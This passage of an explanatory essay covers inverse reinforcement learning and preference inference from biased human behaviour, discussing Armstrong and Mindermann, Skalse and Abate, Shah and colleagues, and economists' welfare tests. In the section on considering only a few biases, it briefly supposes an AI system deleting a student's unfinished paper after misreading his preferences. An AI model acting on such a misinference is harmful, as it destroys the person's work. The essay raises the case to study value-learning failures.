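This matters to anyone who has to act on the preferences they infer. Suppose a friend must bring someone either a donut or a salad, and the value of each to that person could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Whichever the friend brings, the loss could be as large as 2. Tossing a coin limits the worst average loss to 1, and no other strategy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the general result that any strategy risks at least half of the greatest possible loss if every reward function remains possible.

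### Why simplicity doesn't help

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach on pairs of a planner and a reward function, measuring a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to produce it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. A few extra lines can turn that shortest program into any of the degenerate pairs. The pair with no preferences, for example, only needs a reward function that is zero everywhere. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible.

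The argument works only if the intended pair is also much longer than the degenerate ones. The usual way to favour simplicity halves a theory's prior probability for each extra bit of program. If the intended pair were the shortest and a degenerate one needed 20 more bits, the odds would favour the intended pair by about a million to one, even though the degenerate pair would be close to the shortest.

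Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but leave it as a conjecture. A program for behaviour only has to record what people do, while the intended pair also has to record how much of it is bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair must specify the size of this bias for each good. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, between and within cultures, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A particular division of behaviour into preferences and mistakes therefore contains information about whoever made it that isn't in the behaviour itself.

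The conjecture is plausible, but it could fail if human brains work by combining a compact set of goals with a compact planner. The shortest program for the behaviour might then contain the intended pair.

Even then, it would be hard to use simplicity to rule out the pair's mirror image, in which every utility has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the signs back before it starts. Someone who loves salad would instead be described as hating it and reliably pursuing what they hate. The two versions differ in length by only a few symbols, and which one is longer depends on the programming language.

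People easily dismiss such explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they do so using normative assumptions, the paper's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. The theorem about completing tasks before a deadline, by contrast, concerns explanations that are harder to dismiss, because a beta of 0.7 and a beta of 1 are both psychologically reasonable.

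### Two people who never use the gym

Suppose the observer accepts that the person discounts hyperbolically, and knows the discount strength and the amount of noise. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, ask what unlimited data would then reveal about the person's preferences.

They illustrate the problem with a gym. Joining costs 1 unit of utility, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefits are worth 30 the step after. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, before the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so they would rather go home.

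A naive person therefore joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated one doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a resolute agent, who keeps to the plan that looked best at the start and so joins and exercises. With exponential discounting, all three would behave the same way.

Now suppose the observer sees a naive person face these decisions as often as they like, and learns exactly how often the person makes each choice. At least two sets of utilities fit:

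| | Joining | Exercising | Benefits of exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Likes being a member | 1 | −1 | 0 |

For both people, joining looks 1 unit better than staying away, and exercising looks 1 unit worse than going home. Under softmax noise, choice probabilities depend only on these differences, so the first person makes each choice as often as the second. But if we ignore discounting, exercising after joining is worth 14 to the first person and −1 to the second, so a friend who wants to help should push the first to exercise and leave the second alone.

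The observer can't tell them apart because neither person ever chooses whether to receive the benefits, which arrive after exercise. The observer can therefore assume a lower value for the benefits and higher values for exercising and joining to compensate.

Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity exists for naive and sophisticated agents whenever every episode ends after a limited number of steps. Adding the same amount to the value of every action available in one situation doesn't change the choices made there, and there are always utilities that produce the new values. They don't describe the ambiguity exactly for resolute agents. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding result for exponential discounters, whose rewards also remain ambiguous however rich the data.

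The ambiguity matters most to an observer who wants to know what a person would do without present bias, which requires applying a different discount function to the inferred utilities. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two functions weight the next step differently relative to the present, the observed behaviour is almost never enough to determine this. For any set of utilities, another set produces the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the new discounting. They exclude only settings where a person's actions never affect where they end up next.

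The earlier inferences about Alice are still useful, because Evans and colleagues assumed that only the restaurants and the walking had any value to her, while Skalse and Abate allow anything to have value. A similar restriction solves the gym example. If the observer knows that joining costs 1 and gives no pleasure in itself, the benefits of exercise must be worth 30. Observing the person in other settings can also help, for example by showing what they would pay for the same benefits without the exercise.

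### Assuming the wrong discounting

An observer who wrongly assumes exponential discounting will misread the naive gym member who wants to be fit but goes home instead of exercising. An exponential discounter who would rather go home than exercise would never have planned to exercise. So whatever discount rate the observer uses, the observer will wrongly conclude that the person joined because they like being a member.

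Skalse and Abate leave a general theorem about this kind of error for later work. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they prove one for people who discount exponentially at a slightly different rate from the one the observer assumes. They measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all possible ways of behaving identically. If the assumed rate is wrong at all, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

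Suppose an action gives X now and E one step later. The person has a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and their choices show that the action is worth −1 to them. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 will accept any X and E for which X + 0.98 × E = −1.

| Later reward E | Immediate reward X that fits | Value at the person's real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.8 | −0.9 |
| 1,000 | −981 | 9 |

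With the larger figures, the observer would conclude that the person should take an action they sensibly turn down. But this happens only because the data allow E to be enormous. If the observer knows that E can't be more than 100, the sign of the action's value can't change. The theorem shows that a slightly wrong rate can lead to a serious error, not that it usually does. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results.

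They also prove that small errors in measuring behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a person values a donut 0.002 more than a salad and alpha is 1. They choose the donut 50.05% of the time. Someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.95% of the time, and even a million choices might not tell them apart. But an error that counts as large may do little harm, because the measure of error ignores how strong a preference is. If a friend gets this person's preference wrong and picks the salad for them, they are only 0.002 worse off.

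Misjudging the amount of noise is less serious. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this error only rescales the inferred reward, as it did for choices at the counter, so the ranking stays correct. This holds only if the person is noisily optimal. The procrastinator who waits eight days does not meet that condition, and the mistake there was to treat discounting as noise.

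Chan and colleagues found in experiments that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Skalse and Abate (2024) discuss these experiments in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The findings are more encouraging than the theorems, which concern the worst case.

### Considering only a few biases

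One reply to these results is to consider only planners that psychologists have reason to believe in. Evans and colleagues do this by assuming that Alice is one of three types. Their prior assigns zero probability to a planner that seeks out the worst option, so the degenerate pairs never arise.

Known biases can make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who must risk falling into a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward they prefer, so an observer can't tell which one that is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer.

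This approach is weak because its list of biases may omit the right one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, return to the student who underestimates the work, stays up late writing and still misses the deadline. An observer who considers only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An AI system acting on this conclusion could delete the unfinished paper so the student could enjoy writing it again.

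The list also has to cover changes in how a person chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people, including the model of Evans and colleagues, assumes that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. Someone who unexpectedly gives in to temptation at the donut shop three days in a row may take another street on the fourth. An observer who assumes the same type of planner on all four days will have to call some of those choices mistakes.

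### Learning the bias from known goals

If nobody knows which biases to include, an observer could try to learn them by watching someone pursue a known goal. The observer can learn about the person's planner from any difference between what the person does and what would achieve the goal, then use that planner to interpret the person's behaviour when the goal is unknown.

Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people walking around small grids of pleasant and unpleasant squares. The 12 kinds of walker included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted walkers and over-confident ones, each with and without noise. A neural network used 7,000 walks with known rewards to learn how a walker planned, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 other walks.

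Another approach learned the planner and the rewards together, without any known goals. In one version, the network started as an optimal planner and then adapted to the walker, while in another it started without that assumption. The table shows the share of the best possible reward someone would get by acting on what each method inferred.

| Method | All 12 walkers | Naive discounter | Naive discounter with noise |
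|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the walker is optimal | 67.0% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Assume the walker is optimal apart from noise | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Learn the planner from known goals | 89.5% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Learn both, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With no starting assumption, the network learned almost nothing useful about what the walkers wanted, but it was the best at predicting what they would do. For naive discounters on new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 71.1% of actions correctly, compared with 58.6% for the method that used known goals. An observer who picked the method that best predicted behaviour would therefore end up with almost worthless inferences about preferences.

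Shah and colleagues conclude that using a neural network to approximate planning loses more than learning the bias gains. For an optimal walker, the network trained on known goals reached 86.9%, while an exact planning calculation that assumed optimality reached 98.1%. Their conclusion holds for the walkers without noise, but the exact calculation did very badly with some of the noisy ones and averaged only 71.9% across all 12. Learning the planner therefore did much better overall, although an exact calculation that allowed for noise might have narrowed the gap.

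The method assumes that people plan the same way whether or not their goal is known. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different tasks. Temptation is a good example. The easiest goal to know is earning money, but *Working over Time* found that people were much more consistent about money than about work. A model of planning learned from choices about money might therefore miss the bias that affects choices at the donut shop.

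The other assumption is that we know some of the person's goals, which is reasonable in sport. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that choices alone don't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting together, but that beliefs are easier to identify if we know that the server wants to win the game. It is harder to name a meal that a person certainly wants, all things considered, without first deciding what counts as temptation.

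### Interfering with the outcome

Observers can also change what happens to a person and see how they respond. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who learn by trying things and may misperceive the results. Suppose 80% of a cafe's meals are good, but a customer recognises only half of the good ones. That customer will behave exactly like an unbiased customer of a cafe where 40% of the meals are good. An observer who sees only the choices, not the meals, cannot tell the two customers apart, however long they watch.

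Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. Suppose a customer who is sure the cafe is excellent dismisses any bad meal as a fluke. If the observer arranged a long run of bad meals, an unbiased customer would stop coming, while a biased one would keep returning. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run can make the error as small as the observer likes, provided the customer is confident enough at the start.

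However, the same test can fail for the customer who overlooks half of the good meals, because this customer recognises a bad meal and leaves as an unbiased customer would. The observer therefore needs some idea of the bias before choosing the intervention, and must also be willing to serve someone many bad meals.

### Reports, regret and decision times

Evidence about how a person reached a choice can help identify their preferences when the choice alone isn't enough. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and will lose only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. Two opposite goals could explain this action. She may want to win the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting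 him win, and be convinced by his confidence that he will.

If Alice were a computer program, an observer could distinguish between two versions of her by reading the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this method works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

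Decision times are easier to observe, and the study of people dividing money found that observers could learn preferences from times alone, provided people take longer when two options are close in value. Someone who grabs a donut at once probably likes it much more than the salad, at least at that moment. A long pause is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the person hardly cares which they eat, or that they badly want the donut and are trying to resist.

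An observer could also ask people what they want. A smoker who says "I wish I could quit" gives evidence that isn't in a record of their purchases. To use it, the observer has to assume that the smoker is sincere and understands their own motives. The student who misjudges why he goes to so many parties would honestly say that he loves them. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases.

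Regret is also hard to interpret because of its timing. Suppose a donut gives 10 units of pleasure today and does 8 units of harm tomorrow, so eating it is worthwhile overall. Tomorrow only the harm will be left, and the person may well wish they hadn't eaten it. An observer who treats that regret as evidence of a mistake has to assume that the person still gives yesterday's pleasure its full weight.

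### Which ranking counts

Suppose the observer has overcome all these difficulties and knows that the person would order a salad for tomorrow but will take the donut when tomorrow comes, and that neither hunger nor new information explains the change. The friend still has to decide which to bring. More data can't settle this, because the person really has both rankings, and the friend must decide which one should guide them if they want to do right by the person.

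In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to answer without taking sides. They propose that one option counts as better for a person than another only if the person never, in any circumstances, chooses the other when both are available. For example, suppose that for the present-biased person with a beta of 0.5, the donut does 8 units of harm the next day and the salad is worth 0.

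| Immediate pleasure from the donut | Choice a day ahead | Choice at the counter | Better option on Bernheim and Rangel's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Salad | Salad | Salad |
| Between 4 and 8 | Salad | Donut | Neither |
| Above 8 | Donut | Donut | Donut |

The donut in the running example gives 6 units of pleasure, so the test cannot settle the friend's case. The test settles more cases when present bias is mild. With a beta of 0.9, the undecided range shrinks to between 7.2 and 8. But the approach helps least where temptation is strongest, which is where people most want advice.

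Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to set aside choices made by someone who misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to London who step in front of traffic because they look the wrong way. We don't conclude from this that the visitors wanted to be hit. Temptation isn't obviously a misunderstanding of this kind, since someone who chooses a donut may know exactly how eating it will affect them.

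In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that choices can reveal false beliefs if we assume some things about what people care about. For example, someone who makes small bets on a coin presumably cares only about the money. If they bet more on tails after a run of heads, they do so because they wrongly believe tails has become more likely, not because they like tails.

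We can apply this to the naive person who thinks at breakfast that they have a 27% chance of eating a donut at lunch, when the real chance is 88%. They should be willing to accept a bet that pays them 40 cents if they resist and costs them 60 cents if they don't. They expect to gain about 13 cents on average but will lose about 48. The bet shows that walking past the donut shop was a mistake by their own standards, because they did it while holding a false belief about what they would do.

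But a sophisticated person would turn down the bet and still want the salad in advance and the donut at the counter. Their beliefs are already correct, so correcting beliefs can't remove the conflict. We can call the donut a mistake only if we assume that giving extra weight to the present is itself an error, as O'Donoghue and Rabin do when they take the long-run perspective.

One argument for treating the salad as the person's real preference is that, in the present-bias model, they prefer it on every earlier day and prefer the donut only at the counter. The next day, they are left with only the harm. But the counter is also the only place they get to taste the donut. Nor is a ranking made in advance necessarily more careful, since in the Amsterdam snack study people's plans depended on how hungry they were when they made them.

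In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden rejects the search for a correct ranking of a person's options. He criticises the idea that psychology distorts the true preferences of a rational agent inside each person. He thinks what matters is people's opportunity to get what they want, when they want it, even if what they want changes. On this view, a friend bringing someone food should bring both a donut and a salad and let the person choose.

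This approach avoids having to judge other people's desires, and it suits someone who changes their mind. It is harder to apply to people who ask for fewer options. Most people in the phone experiment who could set time limits kept limits that restricted their use. Someone who values opportunity can respect that wish as one more thing people want. But if a person sets a limit in the morning and asks to remove it at night, the phone company can honour only one of the two requests and has to decide which.
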